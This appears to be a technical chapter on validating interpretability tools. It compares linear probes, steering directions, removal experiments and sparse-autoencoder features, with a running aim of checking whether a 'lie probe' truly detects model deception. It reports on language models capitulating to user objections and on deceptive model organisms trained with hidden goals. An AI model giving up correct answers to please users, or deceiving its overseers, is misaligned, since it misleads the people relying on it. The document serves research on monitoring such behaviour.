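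Suppose each activation has two numbers. Within each group both have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.8, and Δμ = (1, 0.5). The inverse of Σ is 1/0.36 times the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), so:

w = (1 − 0.8 × 0.5, −0.8 × 1 + 0.5) / 0.36 = (0.6, −0.3) / 0.36

The concept raises both numbers, but the probe gives the second a negative weight because the two mostly rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting half of the second from the first cancels much of this shared noise. The AUROC is about 0.79 for the probe direction w and 0.73 for the mean difference. The cosine between the two directions is only 0.6, although their scores correlate at 0.78 within each group.

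Steering with w = (0.6, −0.3) would raise the first number and lower the second, whereas the concept raises both. If later layers respond to both numbers, lowering the second partly offsets the effect of raising the first. Multiplying w by Σ gives (0.36, 0.18), which points in the same direction as (1, 0.5), so steering with it raises both numbers in the same proportion as the concept does.

A probe's weights are a filter, and the direction in which activations move with the concept is a pattern. Researchers who decode brain recordings rely on this distinction, which goes back to *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A decoder's weights can mislead a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates before removing tissue. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may put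 weight on a source with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise. For any linear probe with weights w, the pattern is Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the activations from both groups together. Each entry of Σₕw is the covariance between one number in the activation and the probe's score.

The two directions can differ even without noise. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which a model represents "cat" and "happy" along directions that are not at right angles. A cat probe that is unaffected by happiness has to be at right angles to the "happy" direction, so it can't point along the "cat" direction.

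Converting a filter into a pattern doesn't remove a confound. If the deceptive prompts in a contrast set also call for role-play, the mean difference includes the effect of role-play on the activations, and steering with that difference may change the output only because of the role-play component.

### A proposed law joining the two roles

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a mathematical link between reading and steering. They start from the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Here λ is a vector for the text so far and γ is a vector for the word.

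A concept in their sense is something that can change on its own, such as gender, which turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". If the word vectors in every such pair differ in the same direction, that direction is the concept's measurement direction. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then proportional to the product of λ and this direction. Adding the concept's steering direction to λ must make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds between "king" and the French "roi", because language can vary independently of gender. The steering direction for gender must therefore be at right angles to the measurement direction for language.

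For example, suppose the measurement directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. The steering direction for gender is (1, −1), because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 1) is 0. Steering with (1, 0) would also change the language.

Park and colleagues then define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that puts all concepts that can vary independently at right angles. It corresponds to a matrix that converts each concept's measurement direction into its steering direction, if there are enough independent concepts. In the example, the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

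A law like this would be valuable in a nomological network because it predicts from the reading direction which steering direction should work. But the proof assumes that the output word reveals the value of the concept, as "king" reveals a man. No single word reveals a lie, since "Paris" may be a lie or the truth depending on the question. The evidence for the predicted right angles is also in doubt, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that they appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of the literature simply assumes that concepts have linear representations to justify using probes and steering.

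### Where each works best

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how far apart the two roles are in practice. They built a family of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, and λ is now a number that controls how much the covariance affects the direction. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and lowering it turns the direction toward the discriminant. In the two-number example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (8, 1), with an AUROC of 0.75 and a cosine of 0.94 with the mean difference. To compare models, Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-group variance of a single number in the activation.

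Stronger steering changes more of the model's behavior, so a direction could appear to steer a concept well merely because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, they compared the directions' effects on the concept at strengths that produced the same small side effect. They measured this side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences.

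One study examined truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes lay at τ or 3τ and had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best steering directions lay between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ moved the model toward the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The mean difference for truthfulness was almost useless as a probe in Gemma 3 12B, with an AUROC of 0.596, and far better in Qwen3.5 9B, yet it steered both models about equally strongly.

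The separation also held at other layers. Across ten depths, three models and two concepts, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The exact location of the best steering direction is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

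A simple approximation explains most of these results. If behavior responds only to a push's component along the mean difference, the effect is proportional to the strength of the push times the cosine between its direction and the mean difference. The directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and holding the side effect fixed allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. Someone validating a lie probe should therefore steer with its pattern, or with the mean difference from the same contrast set. Weak steering along the probe's weights is little evidence about whether the label is right.

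Steering directions and probes also transfer differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B applies to it directly. Because a probe is a function of activations, transferring it from A to B requires the map from B to A. If h_A ≈ M h_B + b, then w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B plus a constant, so the probe w for model A becomes Mᵀw for model B. Probes lost almost all their accuracy when transferred into Gemma with the rule for steering directions.

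With the right rules, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This weakly suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed. AUROC has a ceiling that hides losses, and on a scale without that ceiling the probes did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance.

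The choice of layer can also make steering fail. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) had Gemma 2 2B continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". A small trained network could recover the next item from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, but steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect. Steering at layer 24 worked. Billa's explanation is that steering with a mean difference works only where the concept aligns with the model's output step. Applying that step to intermediate layers predicted how steerable a concept was across 24 concepts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. A researcher who sees no effect from steering at one layer should therefore try others before doubting the label.

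### Susceptibility and natural dependence

Successful steering shows that the model is susceptible to the direction, meaning that pushing the activations along it changes the behavior. It doesn't show natural dependence, meaning that the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered. Removing the direction tests for this. If an incentive makes a model lie, and the model lies less under the same incentive after the direction is removed, then the incentive was partly working through that direction.

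Suppose a model's tendency to lie is p + 5q, where p and q are two numbers in its activations. An incentive raises p from 0 to 2, while q stays at 0 in ordinary use. Adding 1 to q raises the tendency by 5, so q looks like a powerful lying direction. But removing q changes nothing in ordinary use, because the incentive acts only through p.

Removal can also miss a real dependence, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or the researcher may remove the wrong direction. In the earlier two-number example, removing the probe's direction w leaves the groups with different averages, and a new probe could still separate them with an AUROC of 0.69. Removing the direction of the mean difference instead makes the averages equal, and if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

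In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used removal to study capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because a user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and responded to the answers with objections such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes kept the correct one, they took the difference in activations between the two outcomes. They averaged these differences to get a direction and tested it on questions they hadn't used to compute it.

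Before collecting any data, the researchers decided that a direction was usable only if it had an AUROC of at least 0.70 and beat directions built from shuffled labels. Three of the eight models had a usable direction. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer in two of these three models, and in a smaller model whose direction had not met the criteria.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Correct answers reversed before removal | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
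|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, and it accounted for about a quarter of the reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance, but statistical significance alone does not. The direction in the smallest model had outperformed its shuffled-label control, so researchers using a less demanding test would have reported it as a discovery.

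Three models are too few to establish this pattern. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so removing its direction may have as large an effect as in Qwen2.5 7B. The result for Llama excludes an effect of that size, but Llama belongs to a different family. It also fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations during the removal experiment, with or without the removal. Qwen2.5 14B, whose direction had an AUROC of 0.720, was the natural fourth test, but the researchers postponed it because of the cost.

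The label is also open to question, because the direction may partly reflect the wording of the objections. The study paired each question with each type of objection only once, so whenever a model both held firm and gave in on the same question, it was responding to different types of objection. In a later check, directions built separately for each type all had positive cosines with one another, which makes wording less likely to be the whole explanation. The study did not try steering, so it provides evidence of dependence in one model and none about susceptibility.

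### A valence direction in a maze

Valence is how good or bad a state is for whoever is in it. People might use a direction in a model's activations that is labelled as valence to monitor the model's welfare, so a wrong label could have serious consequences. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied convergent, discriminant and causal tests to one such direction and also tested its other predicted relations.

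The model moves through an 11 × 11 maze described in text, choosing north, east, south or west for 15 moves. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carries the model onto one of these tiles. In half of the runs, a warning three steps earlier names the tile. Each warned run is paired with an unwarned run that has the same maze and wind, so the warning changes the information the model has without changing which tile the wind carries it to.

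After the wind, the model receives a receipt, either a signed number (+15 or −15) or a sentence such as "The wind event added fifteen points to your score". When asked separately, every model correctly stated whether its score had risen or fallen, whichever kind of receipt it received. The valence direction is the mean difference between activations after good and bad outcomes. If it measures the valence of the outcome, its reading should not depend on the receipt's format or on whether a warning came first.

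Li and colleagues measured transfer as the share of above-chance AUROC that survives a change of condition. In Qwen3 4B, a direction fitted on numeric receipts had an AUROC of 0.670 on them and 0.648 on verbal receipts, so it retained 0.148/0.170, or 0.87. All four models retained at least 0.87 from numeric to verbal receipts. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the direction was weak to begin with (AUROC 0.579), and it retained only 0.37 from verbal to numeric receipts.

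The warning had a much larger effect. A direction fitted on warned runs had an AUROC of 0.830 on those runs, but only 0.580 on unwarned runs with the same numeric receipt. It therefore retained 0.24 of its above-chance AUROC. Across the four models, this fraction ranged from 0.24 to 0.55.

These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because outcomes are harder to read in unwarned runs with any direction. In Qwen3 4B, even a direction fitted on unwarned runs reaches only 0.670 on them, which is 0.170 above 0.5. The warned direction keeps 0.080 of that 0.170, or 47%. It keeps about 50% in Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss 20B, and all of it in Gemma.

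Editing the transcripts provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues replayed warned runs of Qwen3 4B, without receipts, and swapped good warnings for bad ones and vice versa, changing nothing else. One turn after the wind, this had slightly reversed the difference in score between good and bad outcomes. Swapping the sentence that reported where the model had landed removed only 18% of the difference. The two swaps aren't quite comparable, because the landing report gives only coordinates while the warning names the tile. Still, the score after the event depends heavily on a sentence from several turns earlier.

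A measure of value should also respond to outcomes that the model expects. The direction, fitted on activations after the wind, began to separate good from bad runs as soon as the warning arrived. Its AUROC then stayed flat until the wind came, or fell by about 0.10 when the warning came six steps ahead. The gap between good and bad scores grew as the wind approached in three of the four models, as it should if the model discounts more distant rewards, but shrank in Gemma. The gap can widen without changing the AUROC if the order of the scores barely changes. However, the direction added almost nothing to predictions of how many points were still to come. Its share of the explained variance was at most 4% in every model, below the 10% that the researchers had required in advance.

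In Qwen3 4B, a warning of a bad outcome shifted the activations by an average of 3.4 units toward the bad end of the direction. Adding this shift to unwarned runs changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while eight random directions of the same length each changed at most 1%. The direction therefore affects the model's moves. But the real warning changed about 41% of moves, so very little of its effect could have come from this shift.

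Removing the direction supported this result. Before the wind, runs with good and bad warnings differed on 31.3% of their moves, and removing the direction reduced this only to 30.3%. Removing it at three layers reduced the distance between the two sets of move probabilities by 1.8%. These removals affected only the last token at one or three layers, so the model could still have recovered the warning from earlier tokens. They are weaker evidence of independence than a null result from removal at every layer would be.

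### After reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B on mazes with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the points it earns. Han and colleagues had reported that such training gives a model directions related to reward, and had proposed an axis of functional welfare on that basis. The same tests before and after training gave these results:

| Test on Qwen3 4B | Before | After |
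|---|---|---|
| Retained from numeric to verbal receipts | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Retained from warned to unwarned runs, same numeric receipt | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Share of the difference that swapping the warning removes | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Direction's share of explained variance in points still to come | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Moves changed by steering at natural strength | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Reduction in the warning's effect after removal at three layers | 1.8% | 19.3% |

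The model's natural dependence on the direction increased about tenfold, while the effect of steering fell. The effect fell partly because the trained model's choice of moves had become more fixed, which makes steering along any direction less effective. Even so, a researcher who only steered would have wrongly concluded that the direction had become less important.

The table describes a single training run. A second run, with smaller batches and a different learning schedule, raised the share of explained variance only to 8.8%.

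The results rule out the interpretation that the direction measures an outcome's valence regardless of what came before it, at least in the Qwen models, where the evidence is strongest. The direction can still fairly be called "value-related", which is a narrower claim, because it carries information about good and bad outcomes and can influence behavior. After training, it also predicts future reward, and the model partly depends on it.

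Someone who holds an appraisal theory of valence could accept the same results and keep the original name. On such theories, how an event feels depends on how the person evaluates it against their goals and expectations, so losing 15 points after three turns of dread may feel different from losing 15 points without warning. The prediction that scores should not depend on history would then be wrong for valence itself, and retention of 0.24 would not be evidence against the label.

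But the results don't favor appraisal over the simpler explanation that the direction partly responds to the warning's text in the transcript. An appraisal theorist also has to specify which way a warning should change the score. If surprise intensifies valence, the scores for unwarned outcomes should be further apart, yet these outcomes were harder to tell apart than warned ones (AUROC 0.670 against 0.830). This result isn't decisive, because AUROC depends on noise as well as the size of the gap. A better test would leave the warning in the transcript but cancel it before the wind arrives, or attribute it to a source that is usually wrong. The model's expectation should then change while the warning's wording stays the same. As with the definition of lying, whoever runs this test has to choose the theory of valence beforehand.

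### Controls for interventions

Steering a model along almost any direction changes its output somewhat, so the effect of one direction means little unless it is compared with others. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown", a direction for trivia questions that the models could not answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers were unstable, it declined to answer 44, 30 and 18 percentage points more often, against 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same side effect. This part of the effect is clearly specific to the "unknown" direction. On questions where a model's main answer was wrong but it sometimes produced the right one, steering toward "unknown" corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers, against 6%, 6% and 9% for random directions. These corrections are therefore not good evidence that the direction helps a model retrieve knowledge.

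Removal needs a stricter random control. An activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so deleting that component does almost nothing. Li and colleagues found that deleting a random direction changed about 0.5% of moves, compared with 8.2% for the valence direction. In their three-layer test, they therefore subtracted the same amounts along random directions as they had removed along the valence direction. The replacement value also matters. In Gemma, deleting the valence component entirely changed about half of all moves, because that component was large whether or not there was a warning. The gentler test of resetting it to its average in unwarned runs lowered the difference between good and bad warnings from about 0.51 to 0.45.

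Matching the side effect makes directions comparable only on the text used to measure it. Two directions that disturb neutral sentences equally may disturb conversations about lying by very different amounts, so it is worth also measuring the side effect on truthful answers in the same format. The steering strength also has to be realistic. At six times the natural shift, steering along the valence direction changed about half of the model's moves. Reporting only this result would make the direction look as important as the warning itself.

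The outcome measured should be something the contrast set doesn't name. If the prompts contain the word "deceptive", a direction built from them may make the model talk about deception without making it deceive anyone. Sadeghi and Becker's test of sentiment is open to a mild version of this objection, since they built the direction from positive and negative reviews and measured its effect on words like "great" and "terrible". The maze avoids the problem because its moves are north, east, south and west, which aren't good or bad in themselves.

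For a lie probe built from instruction pairs, a suitable outcome is the rate of false answers to new questions that don't mention honesty. Steering along the probe's pattern should raise this rate more than steering along random directions with the same side effect. It should also not affect behavior that reflects rival concepts, such as obedience. If the model starts to ignore harmless formatting instructions as often as it lies, the direction may control obedience. Removal should reduce lying when the model has an incentive to lie, without making its answers worse when it has none.

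## Comparing the probe with sparse-autoencoder features

The directions used for steering and removal usually come from labeled examples, but a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. A feature that agrees with a lie probe may therefore give independent support for the probe's label, though how strong that support is depends on how the researcher found the feature.

### Learning features without labels

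A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer vector z, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z says how active one feature is. The function σ sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimize

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

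averaged over millions of activations. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. R(z) penalizes active features, for instance by summing their values, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Autoencoders that keep only the k largest entries don't need it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained autoencoders of this kind on GPT-2, with 16,384 features of which at most 64 could be active at once.

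A feature has two directions. Its row of W_enc determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec is what it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder row works like a probe's weights, so *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. The encoder row is a filter, while the decoder column is closer to a pattern. A researcher should therefore compare the probe's weights with encoder rows, and the mean difference with decoder columns.

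### Where independence is lost

The autoencoder and the probe read the same activations. If role-play has a large effect on those activations, both methods can pick it up.

Researchers also use the concept labels to choose features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) averaged each feature's activity over the positive and the negative examples and kept the features with the largest differences. This is a mean difference computed on features, so it is subject to any confound in the contrast set, such as role-play in instruction pairs. When the task was to recognize the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected features was described as detecting materials for scientific experiments.

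Even a convincing name for the feature adds little independent evidence that the model represents the concept. Usually one language model writes a description from the texts on which the feature is most active, and the description is scored by how well another model can use it to predict where else the feature will be active. Gerasimov and colleagues applied this procedure to an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and some descriptions still scored highly. It is safer to choose the feature from another group's data, before comparing it with the probe.

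### The best of 65,536 features

Suppose a researcher has 200 labeled examples and 65,536 features, none of them related to lying. Each feature's correlation with the labels is then 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07. The largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the largest chance correlation is about

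r_max ≈ √(2 ln N / n) = √(2 × 11.09 / 200) = 0.33

A "lie feature" with a correlation of 0.33 would therefore be no better than the luckiest of 65,536 irrelevant ones.

The formula assumes that the features are independent and their scores roughly normal. Even when both assumptions hold, its estimate is slightly too high, since the average maximum is about 0.30. The average maximum is lower still when features tend to be active together, because they provide fewer separate chances at a high score.

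Sparse scores can raise or lower the maximum correlation. If half of the 200 examples are lies, a feature that is equally active on three lies and on nothing else has a correlation of only 0.12. But if only 5 of the examples are lies, a feature that is active on one lie and nothing else has a correlation of 0.44. One in 40 features that are active on exactly one example would reach 0.44 by chance. If the dictionary had 4,000 such features, about 100 would look like lie features.

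The remedy is to select the feature on one dataset and test it on another. On 200 new examples with balanced labels, a feature chosen by luck will usually have a correlation with the labels between −0.14 and 0.14. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 to measure their effects. Splitting one contrast set at random removes the effect of luck but leaves the set's confounds in both halves, so the second dataset should come from a different source. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels also gives the largest correlation expected by chance, without assuming independence or normality.

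### One concept, several features

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features match concepts one-to-one. They generated sentences with controlled variation in voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and ran them through two small models. Probes trained for each concept correlated with it more strongly than the best single feature did, usually by a wide margin. The probes kept this advantage until the correlation between two of the concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Most features tracked only one concept, but a classifier generally kept improving until it had about ten features.

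On less artificial data, a single feature often does nearly as well as several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used a dictionary of about 65,000 features to classify texts from 113 datasets. Classifiers with one feature averaged 76.3% accuracy, and those with five averaged 80.0%. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that single-feature accuracy on GPT-2 also depends on the dictionary's size, in a complicated way that differs between datasets. A researcher might therefore find a match in one dictionary and miss it in a larger one.

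### The same feature in another training run

A feature is also less useful as evidence if it disappears when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run. By this measure, 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features had accurate descriptions, so any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

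Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability across 96 runs on GPT-2, partly because they compared only decoder directions. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and responded more to word fragments and punctuation. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting stable features, even at four times the number. Together, however, the unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces, which suggests that they covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently.

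Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million and 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. Training on the smaller set gave almost as good a reconstruction, but only 2% of the resulting features had a strict match in the reference dictionary. Training on 50 million activations raised this to 29%.

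Changes to training can increase the fraction of features that are shared. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, which raised this fraction from under 2% to about 35% of the surviving features. But roughly 90% of the features had collapsed, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary.

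These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between similarity in decoder direction, in activity across texts, and in effect on the output. They prove that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together.

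Suppose one run has a single feature for lies, and another splits it into four, each active on a different kind of lie and accounting for a quarter of the total squared activity. Each part then has an activity similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the original. At a threshold of 0.7, none of the four would count as a match, even though they add up to the original feature.

A match between two features can also be lopsided. One study compared two features in a tiny model trained on children's stories, both of which responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The study's method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's squared activity to the second, but this covered only 54.76% of the second's squared activity. A narrow feature for white lies could match a general lie feature in the same way, so researchers should report the overlap in both directions.

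### Responding to a concept and changing the output

A feature that responds to lies does not necessarily cause the model to lie. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

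They then tested how often predictions got the direction of such effects right. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right 91% to 97% of the time across four pairs of models and autoencoders, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from association. The association rate was probably below 50% partly because those predictions used only the last token, so they implied no effect when a feature was active only on earlier tokens.

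Steering a feature can also affect concepts that the feature doesn't respond to. When Mueller and colleagues steered the best feature for each concept, the average effect on that concept was 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on unrelated concepts. The ratio is a somewhat strict measure because small side effects on several concepts add up, but the features' selective responses did not predict these side effects.

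A feature's effect may also change with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from many prompts and compared the changes in the model's next-word scores. Few features pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features tied to operations. For example, the effect of a feature for copying a word from the prompt depends on the word. Lying may resemble copying, because the false answer depends on the question. An inconsistent effect on particular words is therefore not evidence against a lie feature.

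A feature's description is a poor predictor of its effect. Jedryszek and Crook found a correlation of only 0.06 between description quality and steering success, and 0.14 with their weight penalty. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter that uses evidence about both what activates a feature and how it affects the output. On Gemma 2 2B, the filter improved a summary measure of steering by 23.2% over unfiltered features.

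### Features against simple directions

Simple probes remain the better default for detection. For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues chose whichever of five ordinary methods for classifying activations did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with probes built on sparse-autoencoder features among the options, which slightly lowered average performance on the test data. The feature probes gave no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

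The evidence on steering is more mixed. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an instruction while an intervention pushes its answer toward a concept. A language model then rates how fluent the answer is, how well it follows the instruction and how well it includes the concept. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

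Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that the features had been badly labeled. They took tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They kept the 50 best pairs and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the sites' forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Prompting still did better. The results changed only modestly when they selected features without measuring effects on the output, so the features that best predicted a tag often did influence the text.

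This weakens the general case against features but helps less with validating a probe. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep whichever tags had a good feature, while someone validating a lie probe needs a feature for lying specifically. They also used labels to select features, which removes some of the independence that made features attractive.

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on concepts with many values, such as animals and countries, and found that none consistently beat prompting. The most reliable methods represented a concept as a subspace shifted from zero to the average of its examples, and most of their advantage came from the shift. The sparse-autoencoder features had no shift, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

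### What a match, a split or no match implies

If a feature chosen without the probe's labels tracks the probe's score on new data, both among lies and among truthful answers, the probe is less likely to be an arbitrary sum of unrelated cues, because training without labels produced much the same pattern. The match doesn't show that the pattern represents lying, since the model could just as well have a feature for role-play. The feature therefore has to pass the same tests against rival interpretations as the probe. It can also suggest new rivals to test, such as acting if the feature is most active on film scripts. Sorting ordinary text by the probe's own score may reveal the same rivals, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could expose flaws in datasets about as well as features did.

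If the probe's direction for lying splits across several features, lying could be several constructs in the model, or the autoencoder could have divided one construct. Narrower labels are justified if the same features reappear across seeds and have different effects on behavior. If the features change with the seed but still span the same subspace, the division probably comes from the autoencoder's training. The number of features used to rebuild the probe's direction should also be limited, because thousands of decoder directions can add up to almost any vector. A useful control is to count how many features it takes to rebuild a random direction equally well.

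Failing to find an autoencoder feature that matches the probe is weak evidence against the construct, because autoencoders often miss real features. Suppose a real lying direction has a 40% chance of appearing as a feature in any one run, and an arbitrary mixture of cues has a 5% chance. The probability of finding no match is then 60% if the direction is real and 95% if it is a mixture. Someone who initially gave the direction a 50% chance of being real should lower that only to 39%.

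Five runs without a match would lower it to 9% if the runs were independent, but they are unlikely to be. Training for reconstruction favors features that are often active, and lies by the model itself are probably rare in the web text typically used to train autoencoders, so every run could miss the same feature. Training one autoencoder on conversations in which the model sometimes lies would be a better test than repeating the search with more seeds.

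## Comparing the probe with the model's behaviour

Sparse-autoencoder features come from the same activations as the probe, but the model's behaviour is a separate source of evidence, and a nomological network usually includes predictions about it. For example, if a model is lying because of an incentive, removing the incentive should change its answer.

### Which behaviors can test a probe

Spontaneous acts are closest to what most people want a probe to detect. If nobody told the model to lie, the probe can't succeed by recognizing an instruction to lie. But spontaneous lies are rare, and someone has to decide afterwards which replies were lies.

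A model's choices leave less to interpretation, because an experimenter can offer it two tasks, or ask it for a move in a maze as in the valence study, and record the answer. Self-reports are easy to collect, but they are poor evidence about lying, because a model that lies about a fact may also lie about having lied.

Researchers can also test a probe by comparing groups expected to differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave validated by showing that church members and people who never attended scored differently. Finding no difference would have seriously challenged the scale, even though attendance was not the criterion. With models, researchers can create the groups themselves, for example by training one copy to pursue a hidden goal and leaving another unchanged. Models trained to show a particular behavior for study are called model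 organisms.

Cronbach and Meehl expect test scores to match group membership only roughly, and they treat a very close match as suspicious. Some churchgoers dislike the church, so a scale of attitudes toward the church that perfectly separated churchgoers from non-churchgoers would probably be measuring attendance. Similarly, a deceptive model organism doesn't lie in every answer, so a probe that gives all of the organism's answers a high score may be detecting the extra training.

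### Criterion contamination

A model's behaviour cannot validate a probe if it also supplied the probe's training labels. Suppose a language model acting as a judge reads 1,000 replies and calls 300 of them lies, but 60 of the 300 are harmless fiction. A probe trained on the judge's labels for half of the replies may learn to flag fiction too. If it does, it will agree with the judge on the other half, and every mistake they share will count as a success.

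Psychologists call this criterion contamination. In the classic case, a supervisor sees an applicant's test score and later rates the applicant's work, so the rating partly reflects the score. With probes, the contamination usually comes from the labels. Testing on new replies doesn't remove it if the same judge labels them.

Taking the probe's training labels and the test behaviour from different sources makes the comparison a more independent test. For example, a researcher could train a probe on instruction pairs, then test whether it flags answers that the model changes when nothing is at stake. Choosing the probe's layer or threshold by its agreement with the test behaviour would remove some of that independence.

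### What a probe adds to the text

A probe with clean labels may still only repeat what anyone could read in the reply. To check, the researcher needs a text classifier that sees the words but not the activations. Suppose a researcher scores a set of replies with both, and also measures how far the model's later actions contradict each reply. The probe correlates 0.50 with this behavior, the text classifier correlates 0.45 with it, and the two scores correlate 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation between probe and behavior, with the text classifier held fixed, is:

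r = (0.50 − 0.80 × 0.45) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.45²)] = 0.14 / 0.536 ≈ 0.26

About half of the original correlation is left. The text classifier alone explains 20% of the variance in the model's behaviour, and adding the probe raises this to about 26%.

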